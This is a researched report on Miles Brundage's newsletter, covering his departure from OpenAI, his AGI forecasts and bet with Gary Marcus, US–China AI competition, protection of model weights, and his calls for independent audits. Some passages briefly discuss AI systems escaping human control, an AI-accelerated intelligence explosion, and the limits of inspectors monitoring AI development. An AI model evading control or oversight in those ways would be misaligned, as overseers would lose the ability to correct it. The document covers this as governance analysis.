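# Miles Brundage's Substack on AGI readiness, AI governance and independent audits

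## Why Brundage left OpenAI and says the world is not ready for AGI

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to October 2024 and has since written a personal newsletter on Substack. It is mainly about how companies and governments should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In it he argues that AGI is close and nobody is ready for it, that no country or company will have it to itself, that developers will cut corners on safety unless rules and incentives change, and that outsiders need the means to check what developers claim. The argument about timing and readiness came first, in posts from late 2024.

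Before OpenAI, Brundage worked at the US Department of Energy's advanced research agency and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank Institute for Progress. He joined OpenAI as a research scientist on the policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts attack a model to find its faults. The teams also led work on the first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's risks and limits.

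The newsletter is free. Its entry in Reletter, an index of newsletters, is titled *Miles's Substack* and lists an essay scoring humanity's progress on AI governance and a page of career advice before the post on leaving OpenAI. The twelve items Brundage published between mid-January and 19 June 2025 include comments on a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a reaction to a speech by Vice President Vance, a dialogue with the policy writer Dean Ball, and conceptual essays such as "AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid". In January 2026 he used the newsletter to announce the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit he now directs, which promotes outside audits of AI companies.

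### Leaving OpenAI

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage described advising OpenAI's leaders as "essentially my dream job" and gave three reasons for leaving. First, he wanted time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people examined its output from so many angles, that he could no longer write on everything he thought important. He thinks a company may reasonably limit what its staff publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the limits had become too much for him. Second, he wanted to be less biased, and to look less biased, since people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Third, he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. Executives and the board had already heard his view of the company's gaps, and preparing the rest of the world, which includes regulating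 OpenAI, seemed easier from outside. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

Brundage's emphasis has since shifted from his own working conditions, which his 2024 resignation post dwelt on, to the industry's rules. Asked about the new institute, he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that OpenAI had taught him how companies work out safety norms on their own, with nobody forcing them to bring in outside experts. This complaint is consistent with his 2024 reasons for leaving.

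The AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage left. Its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, and Brundage arranged to pass some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building. Obsolete's *End of an Era* described the break-up as news buried in a tweet and took it as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. "Buried" is a little unfair, because Brundage's resignation post covered the team's fate under its own heading.

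Brundage was much warmer about OpenAI than the coverage suggested. He wrote that working there is one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and that in many or most cases people should take the job. He welcomed recent additions to the board, and when he explained why AI companies neglect safety, he added that he did not mean OpenAI specifically. Futurism used his warning as its title, *The world is also not ready*, and Fortune (2024) reported his departure alongside an older dispute, in which chief executive Sam Altman had rebuked board member Helen Toner over a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage's public criticism later sharpened. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he accused OpenAI of misdescribing how it had released its GPT-2 model in 2019.

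OpenAI had offered to support whatever Brundage set up next with money, early access to models and API credits, which pay for the use of models through a programming interface. It promised not to review the work before publication. In October 2024 Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Fifteen months later, *The Launch of AVERI* named funders including several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose systems. No donor supplied a majority of the money. OpenAI was not among the funders named, but it was one of five companies that had offered API credits, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab.

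The resignation post of October 2024 also set out six research topics, which Brundage expected to narrow to one or two after some months:

- **Measuring and forecasting AI progress**, where he thought commercial and academic incentives skewed the existing work.
- **Regulating the safety and security of frontier AI**, including how a company can prove that it is safe without giving away valuable secrets. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most.
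- **Economic effects.** He thought AI could, within years, produce enough growth for everyone to retire early in comfort, given fair distribution, and he wanted someone to work out how a "robot tax" would compare with a tax on computing power.
- **Speeding up beneficial uses**, with a worry that the gap between free and paid models would produce "cognitive haves and have-nots".
- **Compute governance**, the use of computing hardware as a point of control, which is possible because governments can detect and count chips and few firms make them.
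- **"AI grand strategy"**, covering questions such as how far to centralise development and how fast it should go. One idea was a "social cost of silicon", modelled on the single figure that climate economists use for the harm from carbon emissions.

In February 2025 Brundage published a list of five important subjects he would not work on that year. By 2026, proving safety without exposing secrets had become the core of his job.

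### What "not ready" means

In his resignation post, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company is ready for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He is uneasy with the term AGI because he thinks it suggests a single threshold when there is a range of levels. He defines readiness for AGI as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. On that definition, readiness is a matter of degree, and being ready for today's systems may not be enough for next year's. Readiness also requires a company to be able to look after powerful systems and the world to be able to manage them, partly by regulating the company.

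He then distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time. A town with a half-built flood wall is not ready for a flood, but it may finish the wall before the rains. Brundage thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree that nobody was ready. In his view, whether anyone was on track depended on how safety and security culture developed inside companies, how regulation changed their incentives, how capable AI became and how hard it was to make safe. He did not say whether anyone was on track, only that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

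The statement that made headlines, that the world is not ready for AGI, is less alarming than a claim that it won't be ready in time. Few people would say that the world had finished preparing for a technology that did not yet exist. Nobody can judge whether preparation will come too late without some idea of when AGI will arrive.

Brundage had once played down such dates. Some years earlier he had told effective altruists, whose movement aims to do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI forecasts, that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies hardly depend on the exact timeline. By October 2024 he had changed his mind. He now thought that most politicians would not act unless they saw a situation as urgent, citing the many warnings about pandemic preparedness before COVID. He therefore thought someone had to show that AI is urgent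 by measuring what it can do and extrapolating from the results. He hoped to be more convincing as an outsider, since people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from companies.

Anyone who needs policymakers to feel urgency has a motive to conclude that the situation is urgent, and each forecast that doesn't come true on time makes the next warning easier to ignore. Brundage said that the urgency must be real and that advocates must demonstrate it truthfully. Within ten weeks, he had published a forecast and bet money on it.

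### "Time's Up for AI Policy"

Brundage published *Time's Up for AI Policy* in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through problems at length before it answers. He wrote that AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years".

The argument starts with how companies built the existing systems. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, which Brundage compares to knobs. Companies first train a language model to predict text from the internet, adjusting the numbers slightly after each guess. To predict text well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts, style and some reasoning. People or other AI systems then grade its attempts at real tasks, and the company adjusts the numbers again. This process worked better as companies scaled it up, and it worked sooner than many had expected.

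The forecast rests mainly on reinforcement learning, which grades a model's attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. Brundage holds that with enough trial and error, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task. He cited o3 as evidence and thought companies had yet to scale the method up properly on language models. He expected them to do so within months or a few years, while also building bigger data centres, combining the method with agents that operate a computer, and handing more and more AI research to AI. In his view, this requires thousands of people running experiments and fixing bugs, but no new paradigm. He saw no ceiling at the human level and did not expect ideas, chips or energy to run out unless there was a war over AI or a disaster that provoked governments into a crackdown.

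He also insisted that the evidence is public and that companies hold no secret insight. Yet he also asked readers to "please, please trust me" that the chief executives' predictions are not hype, which should be unnecessary if the evidence is open. His answer was that outsiders can see the facts but find them harder to absorb than people who work with the systems every day, so he advised readers to try the models regularly on really hard questions. He concluded that governments had to act within months, with his main demands due by the end of 2025.

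Brundage conceded that he had no airtight argument. The step most open to doubt is the one from "any well-defined task" to "nearly every cognitive domain". Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Tests can provide one for a computer program, and a checker can provide one for a proof, but no comparable test shows whether a negotiating strategy is wise or a biography is good. Brundage acknowledged that some tasks are easier than others to set up for reinforcement learning, but he thought nothing people do on a computer was out of reach.

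### How the forecast has fared

Progress since then has mostly been faster than even attentive forecasters expected. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI #157*, a commentary from February 2026, reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a warning that the figure was very noisy. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had expected a 24-hour horizon only at the end of 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this prediction had failed in early March. By August, AI was proving dozens of theorems, and Cotra also gave up a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a closer look, Cotra found that case more ambiguous.

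Reinforcement learning should do best in mathematics and code, so results there test the easier half of the forecast. Broader measures have risen too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the top score on a general capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI had climbed 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set records on that index and on tests of mathematics, continual learning and game puzzles.

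PostTrainBench offers one measure of Brundage's prediction that AI would take over more of AI research. It scores how well an AI system can improve another, openly available model. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and that Opus 4.6 had the top score of 23.2% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. By August, a system called Locus, from the company Intology, had reached 44.7%. Locus is software built around Anthropic's Opus 5, which scores 34.1% without this kind of software, so part of the gain came from better tooling. With more computing power, Locus also trained models that collectively beat the official, human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. Tuning small models is only one part of a research laboratory's work, but it is the kind of work Brundage had in mind.

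Most of these results come from tasks with a clear score. "Nearly every cognitive domain" is a harder standard to meet, and the last gaps will probably be in judgement about messy events, where feedback comes slowly.

### The bet with Gary Marcus

About ten days after the o3 post, Brundage agreed to a public bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet is fair only to someone who puts Brundage's chance of winning at 10/11, or about 91%, which is roughly what "almost certain" ought to mean. Each man has promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the bet affects only the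 choice of charity.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
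| Top of the field | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

To win, Brundage needs AI to be capable of eight of the ten tasks, and those eight must include at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. For the books and screenplays, the judges will have to rule on taste. Other terms favour him. A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide, even if nobody has built a system for it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but not ten separate systems. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They later narrowed the mathematics task to 20 papers whose proofs draw on existing formal libraries, and AI must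 succeed on all 20.

On the prediction site Metaculus, 54 forecasters at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. *Hurtling through 2026* records that in January 2026 Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or a game as difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The bet's standard is higher because it covers almost any new game. As of December 2026, the bet has a year left to run, and the judges may take months after that to decide.

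Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The most serious objection to Brundage's forecast begins with a question they don't address, which is how quickly people would use such AI.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", they write in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They reject the tendency of both utopians and doomsayers to treat AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms generally to use it is diffusion. Most advances in generative AI so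 far have been in invention, and diffusion happens only as fast as institutions change. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

Someone who holds this view can accept every score in the previous pages and still deny that the world is out of time, because Brundage forecast AI "built and deployed" and the benchmarks measure only what has been built. Brundage noticed this gap himself, complaining in his resignation post that limited AI literacy and limited resources were keeping AI's benefits from spreading.

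Slow diffusion is less comforting about harm, because a criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers needs only the model, while the hospital has to retrain its staff before a model helps its patients. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later contribution from Narayanan and Kapoor's side of the debate, argues for resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than relying on a single chokepoint to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the premise and expects much faster change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make today's judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. The PostTrainBench scores are early evidence for the start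 of such a loop, but they don't show where it would end.

Brundage has not tried to refute the normal-technology view, but argued in January 2026 that outside audits make sense whether or not it is right. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies, and whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe and to stop thieves from stealing card details online. If AI is like them, it should get similar scrutiny, and if it is more dangerous, giving it less is "totally insane". This argument is more modest than his December 2024 one, and stronger, because it holds even if he is wrong about the speed of AI. But it does not justify the deadline, because if institutions take up AI slowly, a government that misses a date by a year or two may still have time to catch up. The end of 2025 passed, and two weeks later Kahn noted that the United States still had no federal regulation of AI.

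## Brundage's case that no country will monopolise advanced AI

Brundage thinks AGI is close, and he expects many countries and companies to have it. He made this case after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 does, and anyone can download it. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell about 17% in reaction.

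Brundage pitched his response to several newspapers and then published it himself on 2 February. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage complained that everyone was discussing what was new about the model. He saw it as one more instance of something he had watched since 2018, when he worked on the release of GPT-2. His argument goes like this:

1. To build AI that matches and then exceeds people, a developer needs scale (millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data) and skill (dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers). There is no secret ingredient.
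2. Whenever OpenAI made an advance, other companies matched it within a few years at most, and typically within months. They usually paid much less, because they could build on what researchers had published.
3. China has enough of both. DeepSeek built R1 with at most tens of thousands of high-end chips, and Chinese companies will get more, a growing share of them made at home.
4. Only a war that ruined both sides could stop China entirely.
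5. So the United States may have the best models, and may serve more people with them, but it will not have a monopoly on superhuman AI.

The second premise describes what has already happened, much of which Brundage saw from inside OpenAI. DeepSeek's R1 fits it well. He estimated that DeepSeek was about two months behind OpenAI. The gap was four months if counted from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024, which is still quick.

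Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Brundage accepts the comparison in a narrow sense. Sputnik showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried hard enough, not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall. Other countries followed, including China and India, and they had to keep their satellites from hitting one another even as they competed.

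### Why he still wants export controls

Brundage disagreed with people who concluded from R1 that American limits on chip sales to China must be useless because DeepSeek could do so much with so few chips. He had already argued against this view in a January interview on the podcast ChinaTalk, saying that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the United States should take them away from its own companies. DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

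His better argument is that developers still need chips after they have trained a model. Even if DeepSeek had a copy of the best model anyone could ever build, already compressed to its smallest form, it would need chips to run that model on cyber defence, homework and cancer research at the same time, and to make hundreds of attempts at each hard problem and keep the best. More computing makes the same model more useful, just as an hour of Einstein's time is worth more than a minute and a hundred Einsteins are worth more than one. Reasoning models increase the need for chips because they use so much computing to answer each question. Brundage thinks this is probably why DeepSeek had trouble serving its new users.

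He admits that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient and may have pushed China to invest more in its own chips, but he argues that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". He would prefer finer controls, perhaps with trackers on chips, that let China use AI for civilian purposes, but he thinks the Commerce Department lacks the staff and tools to run them.

Export controls are consistent with Brundage's argument that no country will monopolise advanced AI. In his view, the controls affect how much AI China has and how soon, but can't prevent it from having any. They therefore provide extra time, which is useful only if governments use it.

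### AI as a liquid

Four months later, Brundage made the point more generally in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, objecting to phrases such as "racing to AGI" because they suggest a single object that somebody will get to first. AI comes in varying amounts. A customer can pay for a model to think longer about a question. A company can run more copies when demand rises and fewer when it falls, and it can train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Progress has also been gradual, with no particular day on which AI began to reason. Brundage concludes that there is no threshold that only one organisation can cross. If one company can build a system, others will do so soon after, or at the same time by using more computing power to make up for worse algorithms.

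Ideas about how to build AI also leak. OpenAI revealed very little about how o1 worked, but the announcement showed that such a model was possible and roughly where to look, and research teams in many countries set to work. Hardware spreads much more slowly, which Brundage describes as having a higher "viscosity". China has spent many hundreds of billions of dollars on catching up in chipmaking and is still behind. He explains the difference by the number of ideas involved. A chip industry has to get millions to billions of them right, while training a particular model takes dozens to thousands.

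This is why a stolen model is worth less to the thief than to its owner. Suppose a company has 800,000 chips and each copy of its model needs eight, so it can run 100,000 copies at once. A thief copies the weights, the numbers that training produced, but has only 8,000 chips, or 1% as many, and can run 1,000 copies. Research that takes the company a day would take the thief 100 days, assuming the work divides evenly among the copies. Or suppose both have the same deadline for the same list of hard problems, and the thief has time for one attempt at each while the company has time for 100. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the thief can expect to solve 2% of the problems. The company can expect to solve 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%, if the attempts are independent and it can tell which one worked.

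A thousand copies of an AI model are too few to run an economy but plenty for a hacking campaign, and a single copy may be enough to help somebody make a pathogen, so a shortage of chips hinders a rival country far more than a terrorist. Brundage accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread to malicious people. He says society currently relies on safeguards at a handful of companies, and he wants governments to start "AI-proofing" everything else much more aggressively.

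### Protecting the weights

If AI is going to spread anyway, securing it can seem like a waste of effort. Brundage half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from a capable state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, published in March 2025, begins with the reasons they might be right. An attacker has to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to secure it. AI companies are also only months ahead of one another, so a company that halved its speed for the sake of security would lose its customers and probably its researchers. Companies can't insist on security clearances either, because so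 many of the people they depend on are not citizens.

Brundage's answer is to protect less, focusing on model weights rather than most algorithmic secrets. Someone can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, so guarding most of them would be too burdensome. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle that file directly, even inside the company. Engineers can therefore design a data centre that lets questions in and answers out without the weights leaving. The private keys that secure online shopping are already protected in a similar way. Some would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people around the world rely on them.

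Brundage envisions a data centre where several people must approve any transfer of weights, equipment at both ends of each cable lets through only certain kinds of data, armed guards watch the building, and well-funded testers keep trying to break in. He asks governments and philanthropists to fund two things that no single company has enough reason to fund itself. One is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it but could not yet handle full-size models. The other is a public library of secure designs, so that each company doesn't have to invent its own.

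A rival could avoid all this by distilling a model from its answers. Brundage thinks people overrate this method, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, whether or not DeepSeek had distilled o1. The aim of security is to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them. But Brundage thinks recreating them gets cheaper every month, so even perfect security would protect a given model's lead only for a while.

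Brundage's account of AI companies' security in June 2025 implies that a determined state could have stolen any model it wanted. He relies on a report from the research organisation RAND, which called for investment to begin at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct lines of attack and describes five security levels, against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. Brundage knew of no company that even claimed to be reliably safe from attackers above level 3, and he thought most could not manage level 3.

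### Could a lead become permanent?

The main challenge to the no-monopoly argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* within days of R1's release. He agrees with Brundage that DeepSeek's efficiency was in line with existing trends and that export controls should be kept and enforced. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, to be close to American models seven to ten months older, so its lower cost did not surprise him.

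They differ over what comes next. Amodei argues that companies spend their savings on larger models, so AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. China might be able to hide a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips, but probably not a hundred billion dollars' worth. If the controls hold, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, "at least temporarily". Because AI can help build better AI, they may be able to make their lead last.

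Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, replied that a world in which only America has very advanced AI is "contrary to the nature of AI technology". They argue that China has the engineers and that Washington can't keep computing power from it forever. They add that scaling has diminishing returns, since ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance. This last point is weaker than it looks, because Amodei thinks a factor of ten might separate an undergraduate from someone with a PhD, and ten undergraduates can't easily replace one good physicist.

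Brundage's own argument has a gap. In February he conceded that the United States might build "dramatically better models" if automated engineers set off an "intelligence explosion", with AI speeding up AI research. In April he wrote in *New Article with Grace Werner* of "the impossibility of an AGI monopoly", without repeating the concession. These positions are consistent if a monopoly means being the only one with powerful AI. But China could have very powerful AI and still be helpless against something far better. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes this possibility, in which American models one or two years ahead pass the threshold of superintelligence while Chinese models are still approaching it. The liquid analogy doesn't rule that out, because gradual progress can still cross a threshold at a particular time.

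I would be rash to treat either outcome as settled,

 with 2027 still to come, but Amodei did make one prediction that the record can already test. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only for the moment, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose.

### The gap in 2026

This was still true in the spring of 2026. On 1 May CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. That is within the range Amodei gave for V3 some fifteen months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier was American. In late November 2026 Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up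 to nine months, and listed export controls among the causes. China has stayed fairly close behind without catching up, which is roughly what Brundage expected.

Other measures make the race look closer. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the US-China gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

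A small percentage gap in scores and a lag of eight months can both be right, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and a few points may take months to gain. Developers can also tune a model to a public benchmark. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable because it used nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held out and uncontaminated. However, CAISI is an American government agency and so not a neutral party.

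The gap also depends on the ability being tested. British and American government testers examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by December its successor, K3.1 Pro, had taken 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model. K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index.

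Moonshot's rise also supports Brundage's claim that no single company will have a monopoly. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

The difference in ability could grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. If AI research went three times as fast, eight months would bring as much progress as two years do now. This is the intelligence explosion that Brundage conceded, and the figures for 2026 can't rule it out.

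### Cooperating with a rival

Brundage argues that because China will have powerful AI, the United States must learn to cooperate with China while competing. In his February post, he named three subjects for cooperation: measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons; sharing lessons on alignment, so that very sophisticated systems don't escape human control; and agreeing on rules for military AI that each side can eventually verify.

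Brundage and Werner turned this into a "dual-track strategy" and pitched it to President Trump as a deal worth making. They point out that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union competed over weapons and reactors while signing arms control agreements and setting up hotlines. They want the United States to reassure China's leaders that American AI does not threaten Communist Party rule. If those leaders felt threatened, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or put the country's resources behind one national champion. China could also probably build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than America could. The two countries would likely verify any agreement by tracking the use of computing power.

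The two tracks interfere with each other. Beijing has little reason to feel reassured by a country that is trying to deny it advanced chips, and Brundage and Werner acknowledge that negotiations will be difficult. Cooperation can also reveal sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the security risk depends on the area. A hotline reveals almost nothing, while a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may reveal something about pathogens to the other side.

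Verification is the hardest part. Brundage returned to it on 18 June 2025, during the bombing of Iran, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He supports proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Lawfare notes that the IAEA is unusual among international bodies in monitoring whether countries keep their agreements. An AI version would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. Brundage thinks chips should be easier to monitor than uranium, because the supply chain runs through one leading chipmaker, TSMC, and one maker of essential chipmaking machines, ASML.

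But Iran was bombed even though the IAEA had access and credibility. Even when inspectors establish that a country is breaking the rules, there may be no agreement on how to respond. Inspectors also face what Brundage calls a "last mile" problem. Large-scale uranium enrichment is fairly easy to verify, but a decision to build a weapon is harder, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build one. AI inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, and they might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its automated research.

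The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that diplomats would have time to act. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous steps in AI could conceivably be hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help inspectors to keep up.

Brundage had written that no one really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran. After the strikes, Iran's president accused the agency of false reports and defended a decision to suspend cooperation with it, according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judged that the attacks had dealt a major blow to the inspection regime as well as to the nuclear programme. A year later, Defense One (2026) reported that Vice President Vance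 had announced the inspectors' return and that Iranian officials denied agreeing to it. An AI inspectorate could lose its access in the same way, with much less time to regain it.

The United States and China are far from having one. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in July. Carnegie recommends modest goals, which it calls "AI safety in parallel", and does not expect the two countries to move in lockstep.

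## What Brundage criticises in AI companies and asks of governments

In his resignation post, Brundage explained why AI companies will neglect safety unless something changes their incentives. A company's interests differ from everyone else's. A developer that releases a dangerous model early keeps the sales, while most of the damage falls on other people. Companies also can't prove to one another how careful they are, so each assumes that its rivals are neglecting safety, or will later despite their promises, and neglects it too. Brundage thinks this is much like the position of governments, which tend to assume the worst when they can't inspect each other's data centres.

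The safety work on which AI companies could cut corners ranges from preventing biased or invented answers to preventing catastrophes. Brundage accepts that the market encourages some kinds of safety, but he trusts it least to address risks that are new, ambiguous, thinly spread, or very unlikely but enormous.

### Two companies and a safety test

Brundage gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how mistrust does its damage. Two companies are about to release similar models. Each can spend three more months on safety testing or skip it. Suppose that either company's profit, in billions of dollars, depends on both choices:

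| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company skips testing** | 8 | 6 |

Each company would rather test if the other does, because a careless release puts off customers. But a company that tests while its rival skips loses most of the market. If *p* is the probability that the rival tests, testing earns 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and skipping earns 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*). Testing therefore earns more only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that would both prefer to test can end up skipping it because neither trusts the other enough. An outsider who could confirm that both were testing would solve the problem without any law.

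If the profit from skipping tests while the rival runs them rises from $8 billion to $12 billion, skipping is more profitable whatever the rival does, and proof that the rival is testing only makes cheating safer. A fine of more than $4 billion would make testing the better choice in every case. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 billion. The table leaves out harm to the public, so even the choice that earns the companies most may be too risky for everyone else.

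### Criticism of OpenAI

Brundage first publicly disagreed with OpenAI two months after he left the company. In late December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in health, education and science. OpenAI said it needed the change because investors wanted conventional equity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Brundage saw "red flags" in the plan. OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights, and he worried that a well-funded nonprofit occupied with charitable work would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company". He wanted the original mission to govern product decisions too, including prices and safety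 measures. The Decoder did not include a reply from OpenAI to these points.

OpenAI later changed the plan. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, found substantial improvements in the version OpenAI carried out nearly a year later, though many of the campaign's concerns remained. The nonprofit kept formal control. However, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who heads the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. A board that supervises itself is a weak check, so the change does less to address Brundage's worry than the nonprofit's formal control suggests.

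In March 2025, Brundage criticised on X how OpenAI had described its release of GPT-2, which he had worked on. In a post called "How we think about safety and alignment", the company attributed its caution in 2019 to a belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage praised most of the post but denied this part. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which is the same gradual approach it now recommends, and that none of this assumed a leap. He objected most to the burden of proof, because he thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment.

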